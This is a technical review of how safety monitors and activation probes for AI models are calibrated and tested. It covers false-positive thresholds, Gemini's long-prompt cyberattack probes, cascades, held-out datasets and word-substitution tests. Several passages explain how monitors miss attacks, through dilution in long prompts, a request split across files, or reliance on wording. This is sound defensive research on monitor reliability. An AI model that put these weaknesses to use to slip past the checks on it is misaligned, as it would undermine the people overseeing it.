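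In the earlier example of 10,000 benign conversations with the threshold at the tenth-highest score, the true false-positive rate has a 46% chance of being above the 0.1% target. Under the certified rule, the threshold would be the fifth-highest score instead. For the equal-variance probe with an AUROC of 0.95, this stricter threshold reduces detection from about 22% to 17%.

Some calibration methods offer a weaker guarantee that needs less data. They keep the false-alarm rate within the budget on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. Schirmer and colleagues distinguish this from keeping the rate within the budget with high probability for the one set the developer has. At a 1% budget, the average guarantee needs only 99 benign examples, with the threshold set at the highest score. But the developer's own threshold then has a 37% chance (0.99⁹⁹) of giving a false-alarm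 rate above 1%. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested thresholds for text classifiers with 100 benign examples and a 1% target. The mean false-alarm rate stayed below the target, but the results varied so much that individual calibration sets could give rates above it. The paper recommends using at least 1,000 benign examples.

Ties between scores can also matter. Gao raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, which keeps the guarantee valid if several benign cases share the threshold score. Probe scores have many decimal places, and no test score in the audit equalled a threshold. But a language model asked to rate requests may give the same few ratings repeatedly. When *ConformalGuard* used GPT-4o as the scorer under a 1% limit, detection dropped from 89% to 56%, and breaking ties at random raised it to 80%.

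The test on ST-WebAgentBench failed at this stage. Gao had 23 independent benign task templates for calibration, but needed at least 29 to certify a false-positive rate of 10%. The lowest rate that 23 templates can certify is about 12%. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor's false-positive rate was zero only because it could not raise alarms.

The shortage is easy to overlook because the test runs alone contained 2,237 scored steps. But many of those steps come from the same template, and a developer can learn little from repeated steps about how the monitor will respond to a new kind of task. The probe's AUROC of 0.874 doesn't show this problem either.

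### How many target cases exceeded the threshold

The other three settings had enough benign data for a threshold at both budgets. The table gives the measured rates on test data.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False positives, 5% budget | Detection, 5% budget | False positives, 10% budget | Detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes, text only | 0.940 | 0.3% | 38% | 5.0% | 67% |
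| High-stakes, text and probe | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, text only | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61% | 11.8% | 74% |
| Refusals, text and probe | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, text only | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, probe only | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |

The joint monitors for high-stakes inputs and refusals detected 64% and 72% of their targets at the 5% false-positive budget. Both figures are below Gao's 80% minimum, which was chosen for the audit and is not a general standard. But both monitors' false-positive rates were also below the 5% allowed. With only 69 benign calibration cases, the rule had to set the high-stakes threshold at the highest benign score, and the false-positive rate on test data was 0.7%. The figures are consistent with a test set of 302 benign inputs, half of a 604-case medical dataset from McKenzie and colleagues.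 If so, 0.7% is two false alarms.

At those measured false-positive rates, the equal-variance formula predicts detection rates of 48% for high-stakes inputs and 57% for refusals. Both monitors detected more than that, so their results are no evidence that AUROC overstated the separation in these two datasets. The high-stakes monitor missed a third of its targets partly because the certified threshold was strict, and more benign data would have allowed a lower threshold.

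More data would have helped the refusal monitor less. Gao also tried an uncertified threshold for its probe, chosen without the extra margin for sampling error. With a 5% false-positive budget, the probe detected only 75% of cases. With a 10% budget, detection rose to 81%, just above the minimum, but the false-positive rate was 11.4%, which exceeded the budget. A later experiment moved more of the existing data into calibration, but this didn't solve the problem.

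Another flaw in the refusal data was that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the published training data, and 52 of these were in Gao's calibration set. The overlap made little difference. On the 762 requests that appeared only in the test, the joint monitor's AUROC was 0.943 and its detection rate at the 5% budget was 71%.

Probes added a good deal to the text monitors in these two settings. At the 5% budget, the joint monitor detected 26 percentage points more high-stakes inputs than the text monitor (95% confidence interval 15 to 43) and 11 points more refusals (8 to 14). At the 10% budget, the gains shrank to 8 and 4 points, and the interval for high-stakes inputs included zero. These gains are the main reason Gao explicitly denies that activation monitors fail in general. The high-stakes comparison is less demanding than the others because its text monitor used only word patterns,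 and a stronger text classifier might have narrowed the gap.

The gap between ranking and detection was widest on AgentDojo. A probe that averaged activations over the whole request had an AUROC of 0.922, but of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget. It raised no false alarms at either budget, so its certified thresholds were above every benign case in the test and nearly every harmful one.

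However, the AUROC compares individual attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. Taking the highest score from several safe attempts raises the benign scores, so a probe can rank single attempts well and still have trouble separating cases. The averaging probe was also a secondary analysis. Gao's main probe, which used the activations at the last token of the request, caught two of the 38 cases. Its case-level AUROC was 0.803, too low to suggest strong detection.

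The result also depends on how many attempts make up a case. When Gao counted only the first attempt, the text monitor detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% budget, compared with 2 of 38 over ten attempts. When Gao analyzed each of the ten attempts separately, the joint monitor's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96%. These rates vary too much to forecast how well a monitor would work on an agent that makes only one attempt.

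Gao decided before the test that it needed at least 40 unsafe cases, but it had only 38. Gao therefore labeled the evidence insufficient and didn't run more cases to reach the target. The averaging probe detected none of the 38, so its true detection rate for cases of this kind is unlikely to be much above 9%, and two more cases would hardly have changed that result. A bigger limitation is that both prospective tests used a single layer of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the AgentDojo test used only one kind of attack.

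Developers can also train a probe for the part of the ROC curve that matters for an alarm. Gao retrained the refusal probe to maximise partial AUROC for false-positive rates up to 10%, instead of ordinary classification accuracy. Ordinary AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget, detection rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. A developer choosing by ordinary AUROC would have picked the original probe, which did worse on both measures at that budget.

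This result was exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data. Gao then specified a second version in advance, aimed at the 5% budget, but detection fell from the original's 72% to 57%. Training on partial AUROC therefore doesn't reliably give a better alarm.

### Whether the false-positive rate held on new data

The certified threshold is valid only if the benign cases in use are independent draws from the same population as the calibration cases. Under that condition, Schirmer and colleagues tested the high-probability version on mathematical reasoning and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, and false alarms stayed within the chosen limits.

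The AgentDojo probe's false-positive rate exceeded its limit. At the 10% budget, Gao's calculation gave 95% confidence that the rate was below 8.9%, but on the test cases it was 18.7%, or 14 false alarms in 75 benign cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same population, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. It is therefore much more likely that the test cases differed from the calibration cases than that the result was bad luck, even though both sets came from the same benchmark and the agent, probe and threshold were unchanged.

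The text monitor failed in almost the same way, raising 15 false alarms in the same 75 cases, so the cause was probably not specific to activations. Gao had put different user tasks in the two sets, so the monitors were tested on new tasks, as they would be after launch. A new task can contain unfamiliar documents and tool results that raise the scores of harmless attempts.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of work. AgentDojo's tasks fall into four groups, one of which involves the messaging application Slack. At the 5% budget, the text monitor's false-positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14% in Slack tasks, where both of its false alarms occurred. The 14% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 14 benign cases. All the correct detections at that budget were in Slack tasks too, so people using the agent for anything else would have had no protection.

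A much larger calibration set doesn't prevent this kind of failure. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set thresholds for seven monitors, two of them activation probes, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. With that many prompts, sampling error could plausibly bring the true rate to about 1.2%. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations, which Karne filtered in the same way.

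The two collections differ in details that a developer might not think to check, since both contain ordinary people's requests to chatbots and look like reasonable substitutes for each other. After filtering, 79% of the LMSYS prompts were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts, and more than a quarter of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal information. Karne doesn't establish which of these differences raised the scores. More WildChat prompts would have made the 1% estimate more precise but would not have shown that it was wrong for LMSYS.

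Recalibrating on the LMSYS prompts restores the 1% rate there but reduces detection. With the new thresholds, the monitors flag only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. Karne also tested the monitors on 344 harmful requests that the underlying model refused when they were blunt but answered when they were worded more softly. The linear probe missed 270 of them with the WildChat threshold and 326 with the LMSYS threshold.

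## Google's Gemini probes: chosen on short prompts, tested on long ones

Researchers at Google DeepMind knew in advance that their probes would have to handle long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training probes on prompts that long is slow and expensive. Kramár and colleagues therefore used short prompts to train nearly all their probes and to set the thresholds, then measured errors on both short and long prompts. Some probes with similar error rates on short prompts had very different error rates on long ones. Two missed most of the long attacks, and another flagged most of the long harmless prompts.

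### The data behind each decision

The probes flag requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. The researchers used nine kinds of prompt and gave each kind of error a weight.

| Prompts | Training | Validation | Test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless, ordinary | yes | yes | yes | 50 |
| Short, harmless, about security | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Multi-turn, harmless, about security | yes | no | yes | 2 |
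| Long, harmless | no | no | yes | 50 |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes | 5 |
| Published jailbreaks | no | no | yes | 5 |
| Attacks rewritten by Gemini | no | no | yes | 5 |

The harmless security prompts resemble attacks, such as one asking how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. Even the ordinary short prompts differ between training, validation and testing. The training prompts came from one Google product and the validation and test prompts from another. The test prompts are all coding requests, which the validation set lacks entirely.

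Only two of the nine kinds of prompt are in the validation data, so the threshold for each probe is the one that minimises

(50 × false-positive rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

on short prompts. One extra percentage point of false positives counts as much as ten points of misses. The weight of 2 for security questions affects only the final test score. The researchers originally gave misses a weight of 1, but changed it to 5 after seeing very high miss rates. They published the results for both weights.

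### How length changes a score

The researchers built synthetic long prompts by taking a short request, having Gemini name related public code repositories, and filling the rest of the prompt with code from those repositories. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The researchers discarded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks because the same requests appeared in the short training data.

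Suppose a harmful request takes up 50 tokens, each scoring 6 points higher than the surrounding text. The request raises the mean score by 0.3 points in a 1,000-token prompt, but by only about 0.0003 points in a 900,000-token prompt, where ordinary variation between codebases would hide it.

An attention probe takes a weighted average instead. It computes a relevance value for each token from the activations, and the token's weight is proportional to the exponential of that value. Suppose 20 harmful tokens each have a relevance value 8 higher than the rest, so each weighs about 3,000 times as much as an ordinary token. In a 1,000-token prompt, they have 98% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt, they have only 6%, because there are far more ordinary tokens. Training only on short prompts does little to make the gap in relevance values larger than short prompts require.

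Taking the maximum score avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt then has more chances to trigger an alarm, as does an agent's task with more steps. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million probability of scoring above the threshold, the probability of an alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar scores, so the real increase would be smaller, but a threshold that works on short prompts can still be far too low for long ones.

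Kramár and colleagues tried two main designs to handle long prompts. MultiMax takes the highest token score from each of several scoring heads and adds them up. The rolling design takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single stray token has less influence. They also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

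### Error rates on short and long prompts

The table lists the twelve probes trained without long prompts, ordered by their miss rate on short attacks. Some used different pooling rules in training and testing, so each name gives the training rule first.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless flagged | Long harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling / MultiMax | 8.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
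| Attention / MultiMax | 8.4% | 0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling / MultiMax, 20 heads | 8.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.5% |
| Rolling / rolling | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve, early | 9.3% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| MultiMax / MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| AlphaEvolve, final | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention / attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Linear, mean / moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
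| Rolling / rolling, 20 heads | 11.4% | 5.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Linear, mean / mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| MultiMax / MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |

The mean-pooled linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, and the attention probe missed 10.0% and 87.9%. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs.

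Probes trained in the same way as the attention probe, with only the pooling rule changed to MultiMax after training, had the opposite failure. They caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The 20-head MultiMax probe had the worst false-positive rate, flagging 82.1% of long harmless prompts compared with 1.1% of short ones.

Changing the threshold might repair some of these failures but not others. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, the linear probe's two error rates imply a d′ of about 3.4 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones. At 0.2, long attacks and long harmless prompts score almost the same, so no threshold would separate them well. The 20-head MultiMax probe caught every long attack, so a higher threshold for long prompts might remove many of its false alarms without causing many misses. The published rates are for only one threshold, so we can't tell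 from them how much this would help.

The rolling probe separated attacks from other prompts about as well on long prompts as on short ones, with an implied d′ of 4.1 on long prompts and 3.8 on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose it for their later experiments. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, probably 7 of 231, since nearly all the published long-attack rates are consistent with a total of 231 prompts. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 1% and 6%.

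The researchers also trained an attention probe on long prompts. It missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, so the original attention probe had failed on long prompts because of its training data, not its design. But the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much. The researchers evaluated this probe separately from the others, so small differences in results may not mean much.

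In *Speculative Probing*, Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026) independently tested MultiMax on another model, Qwen3.5-9B. They inserted passages containing personal information into documents of up to 2,048 tokens. MultiMax detected them with 100% accuracy on 100 test documents, compared with 72% for a small neural network that saw only the average activation. The two probes read different layers, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. The experiment supports the dilution explanation, but it doesn't show that MultiMax works at lengths it wasn't trained on, because the training documents were as long as the test documents.

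Google's synthetic prompts may be easier than real ones in some ways. Each long attack contains its harmful request in one piece, which suits a probe that looks for the highest-scoring window. An attacker could spread a request over several files so that no ten-token window looks suspicious. The harmless long prompts are all coding requests and public code. Long legal documents, chat histories, records of an AI agent's work or a security company's private codebase could give different false-positive rates. The study also has no results for lengths between the short attacks, which are under 10,000 tokens, and the long prompts, which are close to the maximum, so a developer can't tell where the errors begin to rise.

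### Whether short-prompt results ranked the probes correctly

The paper doesn't list error rates on the validation data, but the short-prompt test results are a reasonable substitute. If those results predict performance on long prompts, the probes should rank in roughly the same order on short and long prompts. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two orders match, and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

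Across the twelve probes, the correlation between miss rates on short prompts and miss rates on long prompts is 0.43, and the correlation for false-positive rates is the same. With a sample of only twelve, unrelated rates would show a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in six.

Part of the difficulty is that the probes differ little on short attacks. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 431 short attacks. At that size, a miss rate near 10% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points. Ten of the twelve probes miss between 8.1% and 11.4% of short attacks, so much of their order could be due to chance. Their miss rates on long attacks range from 0% to 87.9%.

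The short-prompt results are more useful when false positives and misses are combined into one weighted error. With the 50-to-5 weighting that the researchers used to set thresholds, the correlation between error on short prompts and error on long ones is about 0.6. The five worst probes on short prompts include the four worst on long ones. Among the seven best on short prompts, however, the correlation is about −0.5. A developer could have used the short results to reject some bad probes, but not to choose among the good ones. For example, the attention probe had a lower weighted error on short prompts than the rolling probe that the researchers selected, but it missed 88% of long attacks.

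A probe's pooling rule was a better guide to how it would fail on long prompts. Across the twelve probes, the correlation between the miss rate on long attacks and the false-positive rate on long harmless prompts is −0.92, so the probes that caught the most attacks also tended to flag the most harmless prompts. This fits the idea that length mainly moves all of a probe's scores up or down. The two probes that average over the whole prompt missed at least 88% of long attacks and flagged at most 0.5% of long harmless prompts. The five with MultiMax pooling missed at most 1.7% and flagged between 1.8% and 82.1%. A developer could have predicted which kind of error a probe would tend to make without collecting any long prompts, but not how often it would make it.

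Kramár and colleagues also compared the designs on public datasets, using Google's open model Gemma 2 9B and test examples of the same kind as the training examples. The attention probe and the final AlphaEvolve probe tied for the highest median AUROC, at 0.983, just ahead of the rolling probe at 0.979. These tasks, such as classifying news stories and ethical judgements, have little to do with cyberattacks. Still, one of the two probes that tied for first without a distribution shift had the second-highest miss rate on long attacks.

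### What validation could find among 100 seeds

Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, so the same design can produce different probes. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds and kept the probe with the lowest validation loss, the weighted error used to set the threshold. They then measured that probe's test loss, a weighted error over the test sets.

This choice lowered test loss by 0.008 on average, and by 0.003 for the median design, compared with the seed that had the median validation loss. Other seeds were often much better. The table shows four of the ten designs for which Kramár and colleagues report these figures.

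| Design | Median seed | Seed chosen by validation | Best seed on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling / rolling | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| Attention / attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Rolling / MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.076 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| Linear, mean / moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |

Over all ten designs, the best seed beat the median by an average of 0.021, so selection by validation loss achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. This somewhat understates how well the method works, because the best of 100 seeds on the test data was partly lucky with those particular prompts. But for the moving-average probe, the seed with the lowest validation loss did slightly worse on the test data than the median seed, and another seed had nearly half its test loss. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might help.

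The results with the original weights show how little validation revealed about long prompts. When misses counted for 1 instead of 5, the 20-head probe trained with rolling windows and tested with MultiMax flagged 0.2% of short harmless prompts instead of 0.4%, but its false-positive rate on long harmless prompts rose from 6.5% to 19.3%. A stricter threshold can't make the same probe flag more prompts, so the change in weight almost certainly led to the choice of a different seed.

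The choice of design mattered more than the choice of seed. Median-seed test loss ranged from 0.027 for the rolling probe to 0.084 for the moving-average probe. However, the test loss includes the long prompts, so a developer with only short validation data could not have compared the designs this way. The researchers picked the rolling probe after seeing the test results, over a version with slightly lower test error but much wider error bars. The AlphaEvolve search used some long-context data as feedback, although the final training of the probes it found did not. The long-prompt results for the best designs therefore partly reflect selection, and their errors might be somewhat higher on new data.

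The error bars are wide even without that problem. The researchers resampled their seeds to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the procedure. The rolling probe beat both linear probes every time, but it beat the final AlphaEvolve probe only 51% of the time. These intervals account for variation between seeds but not for the limited number of test prompts. Neither these intervals nor ones that account for the number of prompts capture the difference between synthetic long prompts and real ones.

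The overall test scores also call for some caution. The selected probe's published test error is 2.64%, but applying the stated weights to its nine published error rates gives about 4.2%. The separate rates are more useful for forecasting anyway, since a company's traffic won't contain the nine kinds of prompt in the proportions the weights imply.

### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

The researchers also tested the two-threshold arrangement, called a cascade, using a prompted Gemini model to classify the prompts that scored between the thresholds. The best cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix also gives the figure as about 3%. This cascade had a lower test error than the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

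Sending more prompts to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe was sometimes right about clear cases that Flash got wrong.

With a cascade, the developer has to forecast different quantities. The miss rate becomes

share of attacks below the lower threshold + share between the thresholds × the larger model's miss rate on those.

If 3% of attacks score below the lower threshold, 20% score between the two thresholds, and the larger model misses a tenth of those, the cascade misses 5% of attacks. Similarly, the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that score above the upper threshold plus the share that score between the thresholds and are wrongly flagged by the larger model. The probe no longer has to classify borderline cases correctly, but the developer still has to know how often attacks will score below the lower threshold, because the larger model never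 sees those attacks.

Long prompts can cause that error. A cascade built on the mean-pooled linear probe would pass nearly all long attacks without a second check. Lowering the lower threshold wouldn't help much, because the probe hardly separates long attacks from long harmless prompts, so the larger model would have to check almost all of both. A MultiMax probe that gives many harmless prompts high scores is easier to combine with a larger model, because the developer can raise the upper threshold so that the larger model checks those prompts before the system refuses any.

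Those extra checks could be expensive. Suppose 1% of prompts have 900,000 tokens and the rest have 1,000. The long prompts contain 90% of all tokens, so the cost depends largely on what share of them the probe sends on. A developer can measure that share on unlabelled traffic before launch by counting the long prompts that score between the thresholds. The count won't include attacks that score below the lower threshold.

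It is also unclear how well the published cascade results would hold on new data. Kramár and colleagues write in one place that they set the two thresholds on validation data, and in another that they got the results by trying different thresholds on the test data. They argue that the second procedure does little harm because it varies only one parameter. The lowest error on the resulting curve is still likely to be somewhat optimistic, and most of the error bars on the curve overlap.

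The larger model, Flash, missed 8.6% of short attacks and 6.1% of long ones, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's miss rate rose from 11.4% on short attacks to 55.4% on long ones.

*LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 configurations of language-model safety classifiers on harmful texts surrounded by harmless Wikipedia passages. As the total length grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the average detection rate fell by 50 percentage points. The share of harmless inputs classified correctly fell by only 1.3 points, so a developer monitoring false positives would have seen little sign of a problem.

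Chen and colleagues also filled the space with copies of the harmful text, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length. Detection fell by 18 points with these copies and by 51 points with harmless text, so most of the loss came from dilution, as it did for the probes that average over the whole prompt. A cascade that combines one of those probes with this kind of classifier could miss the same long attacks at both stages.

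## Tests on unseen datasets and reworded prompts

A developer can anticipate that real prompts will be longer than test prompts, but may not notice other features of the training data that a probe depends on. The usual offline test doesn't reveal them. Developers typically shuffle their labelled prompts, train on most of them and test on the rest. This random split puts prompts from every source in both parts, so any difference between sources that helps the probe classify prompts in training helps it just as much in the test.

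Suppose a developer trains a probe on harmful examples from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and harmless ones from the emails of the energy company Enron. The probe could separate the two almost perfectly by recognising emails. Even with better harmless examples, it could rely on topic if the harmful prompts alone are about weapons, or on vocabulary if they alone contain words such as "bomb". In each case, its AUROC on the held-out prompts would be close to 1, even if it couldn't tell a harmful request from a legitimate one on the same subject.

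In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and trained a classifier to name the dataset each prompt came from. The classifier used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, and was right 89% of the time. Many of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the dataset is often enough to label a prompt correctly.

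A classifier may also score well using only the words in a text. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained two classifiers on the frequencies of words and of short character sequences, without activations, and they reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on a conventional test. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that a simple word-frequency classifier was more than 95% accurate on most pairings of a harmful and a harmless dataset.

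Any developer can run this check by training a text-only baseline on the same examples as the probe. If the baseline is also nearly perfect, the test is too easy to show whether the probe recognises harm. The probe may still have learned something better than word counts, but only a harder test could show it.

### Holding out whole datasets

One harder test uses datasets that were not used in training. The most favourable results come from McKenzie and colleagues, whose high-stakes data Gao later re-scored at fixed thresholds. They trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples written by GPT-4o. At first GPT-4o relied on giveaway words, so the researchers had it invent situations and then write messages for each one in varied tones, lengths and languages. They also trained a word-count classifier and removed the examples it classified most confidently.

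McKenzie and colleagues then tested the probes on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions and attempts in several languages to provoke harmful replies. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. In their summary of the work, they report that 32 labelled examples from the target dataset raised the mean to 0.94 and 256 raised it to more than 0.97.

Real traffic is probably harder than these datasets. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test examples, so the probes may partly have learned quirks of its labelling, although people agreed with its labels 87% of the time. The researchers also discarded test cases that GPT-4o rated as middling or uncertain, which a deployed monitor has to score. Even with those cases removed, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model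 monitor.

The labelled target examples may also be hard to get. Half of the 32 were high-stakes. For a misuse monitor with a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a developer would have to label about 160,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 16 harmful ones, and about 1.3 million to find 128. Labelling only conversations that an existing monitor has flagged would be quicker, but would leave out the kinds of harm that monitor misses.

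Fomin tested generalisation more systematically, training a linear probe on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out. Fomin merged two similar datasets and repeated this for each of the resulting 17. The probes looked for malicious prompts, such as harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in emails or tool results. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which tests on prompts from the same sources as the training data, to 0.912 with whole datasets held out.

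On three other models, the probes had AUROCs of 0.998 or 0.999 in cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 on held-out datasets. Cross-validation scores were little help in predicting which model's probe would generalise best. Llama's probe scored lowest of the four in cross-validation but second highest on held-out datasets.

Six of the datasets come with their own test sets. For each one, the table gives the probe's accuracy with and without training on prompts from the same dataset.

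| Dataset | Same dataset in training | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (business emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The Enron emails are all benign, so every error on them is a false positive, and the probe's false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Mosscap contains only attacks, and the miss rate there rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. The first column ranks the datasets in roughly the same order as the second, with a rank correlation of 0.71, though six unrelated pairs of figures would give a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. The first column does not indicate the size of the loss, which ranges from 1 to 25 percentage points.

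Holding out datasets also shows how much error rates vary between unfamiliar sources. At the same nominal threshold, the false-positive rate on the five entirely benign datasets ranged from 0.4% to 17.4%, and the miss rate on the six entirely malicious ones ranged from 1% to 57%. A developer expecting traffic from a new source can conclude only that its error rates may fall somewhere in these ranges. Detection rates also differ between models. Llama's probe detected 99% of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool results, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of them.

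The overall AUROC of 0.912 compares scores from 17 separately trained probes, so differences in the probes' score scales could lower it. The accuracies on individual datasets don't have this problem, and they also show large losses.

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only one harmful and one harmless dataset. On new prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was above 98% for all seven models they tested, but the probes detected only 0% to 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. One probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 detected none of the HarmBench prompts but flagged 10% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions.

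Both studies tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing them gives some idea of how much varied training data helps. Wang and colleagues' two probes detected 15% and 42% of AdvBench, and 8% and 29% of HarmBench. Fomin's detected 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. The studies used different classifiers and thresholds, but both took activations from the last layer near the end of the prompt, so Fomin's wider range of training sources probably explains much of the difference. Some of Fomin's advantage on AdvBench may also come from including HarmBench, which is rather similar, in the training data.

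Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its source datasets, and the best raised average accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. One method removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the source dataset. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of attacks and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some of those directions carry information about both the dataset and the attack.

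### Deleting and replacing words

Holding out a dataset changes topic, vocabulary, style and format at once, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which of them the probe relied on. Editing individual words gives a more specific answer. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a message asking whether it was wrong to collect a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". Their probe classified it as high-stakes, but as low-stakes once they deleted "emergency". Reassuring words could push the probe towards low-stakes, as in prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

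*The Illusion of Intent*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies this idea to whole datasets by removing the words that best predict the label. The AUROC of probes on several models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probes now usually ranked harmful prompts below benign ones. The removed words had evidently been keeping the scores of harmful prompts high.

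This is strong evidence that the probes relied on vocabulary, but it doesn't help much in estimating the miss rate in deployment. Removing the key words from a harmful request may make it harmless, so the original labels may no longer be correct. Attackers also need the model to understand what they want, which limits how many words they can leave out.

Wang and colleagues instead used GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in prompts with harmless ones while keeping the sentence structure, for example turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The edited prompts are harmless, so any that a probe flags are false positives. Across three models and four collections of prompts, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the edited prompts.

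The probes had therefore learned more than a list of dangerous words. Wang and colleagues suspected the probes were responding to how the requests were phrased, so they had GPT-4o rephrase the edited prompts while keeping their harmless meaning. The probes then classified between 83% and 100% of them correctly. A probe can depend too heavily on both sentence form, which researchers can test by replacing words, and vocabulary, which they can test by deleting them.

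### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Schwarz tested whether probes could separate harmful from harmless requests about the same subject. In a pair, one request might involve analysing a malicious program after an authorised investigation begins, and the other adapting it for an unauthorised attack. Language models wrote the candidate pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled all of them by hand, keeping 450. The main results come from a set of 70 pairs.

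The basic probe was the difference between the average activations of 100 AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Schwarz built one for each of five models and set the threshold to catch about 95% of further AdvBench requests. The conventional test measured how well the probe separated the remaining AdvBench requests from XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process". AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five models on this test, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the 70 pairs.

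Schwarz also tried other classifiers on the same training data and trained a third kind of probe on a broader set of about 3,000 requests in 43 categories. The table shows the error rates with the thresholds unchanged.

| Probe | Harmful detected, conventional data | Harmless flagged, conventional data | Harmful detected, matched pairs | Harmless flagged, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 94–98% | 0–1.2% | 94–100% | 69–99% |
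| Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers | 92–97% | 0% | 20–67% | 0–21% |
| Two covariance-based probes, broader training data | 95% | 0.2% | 87–97% | 13–26% |

The conventional figures in the bottom row come from the examples Schwarz used to set the threshold, so they are somewhat optimistic. The two kinds of probe in the top two rows performed almost identically on conventional data, but on the matched pairs one flagged most of the harmless requests and the other missed many of the harmful ones. A developer with only the conventional results could not have predicted which error each kind would make.

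The broader training set gave a better balance, as it seems to have done for Fomin, but the false-positive rate on the pairs was still at least 60 times the rate on the calibration data. On Schwarz's three other sets of pairs, these probes flagged 5% to 14% of harmless requests, but their detection rate fell as low as 56%.

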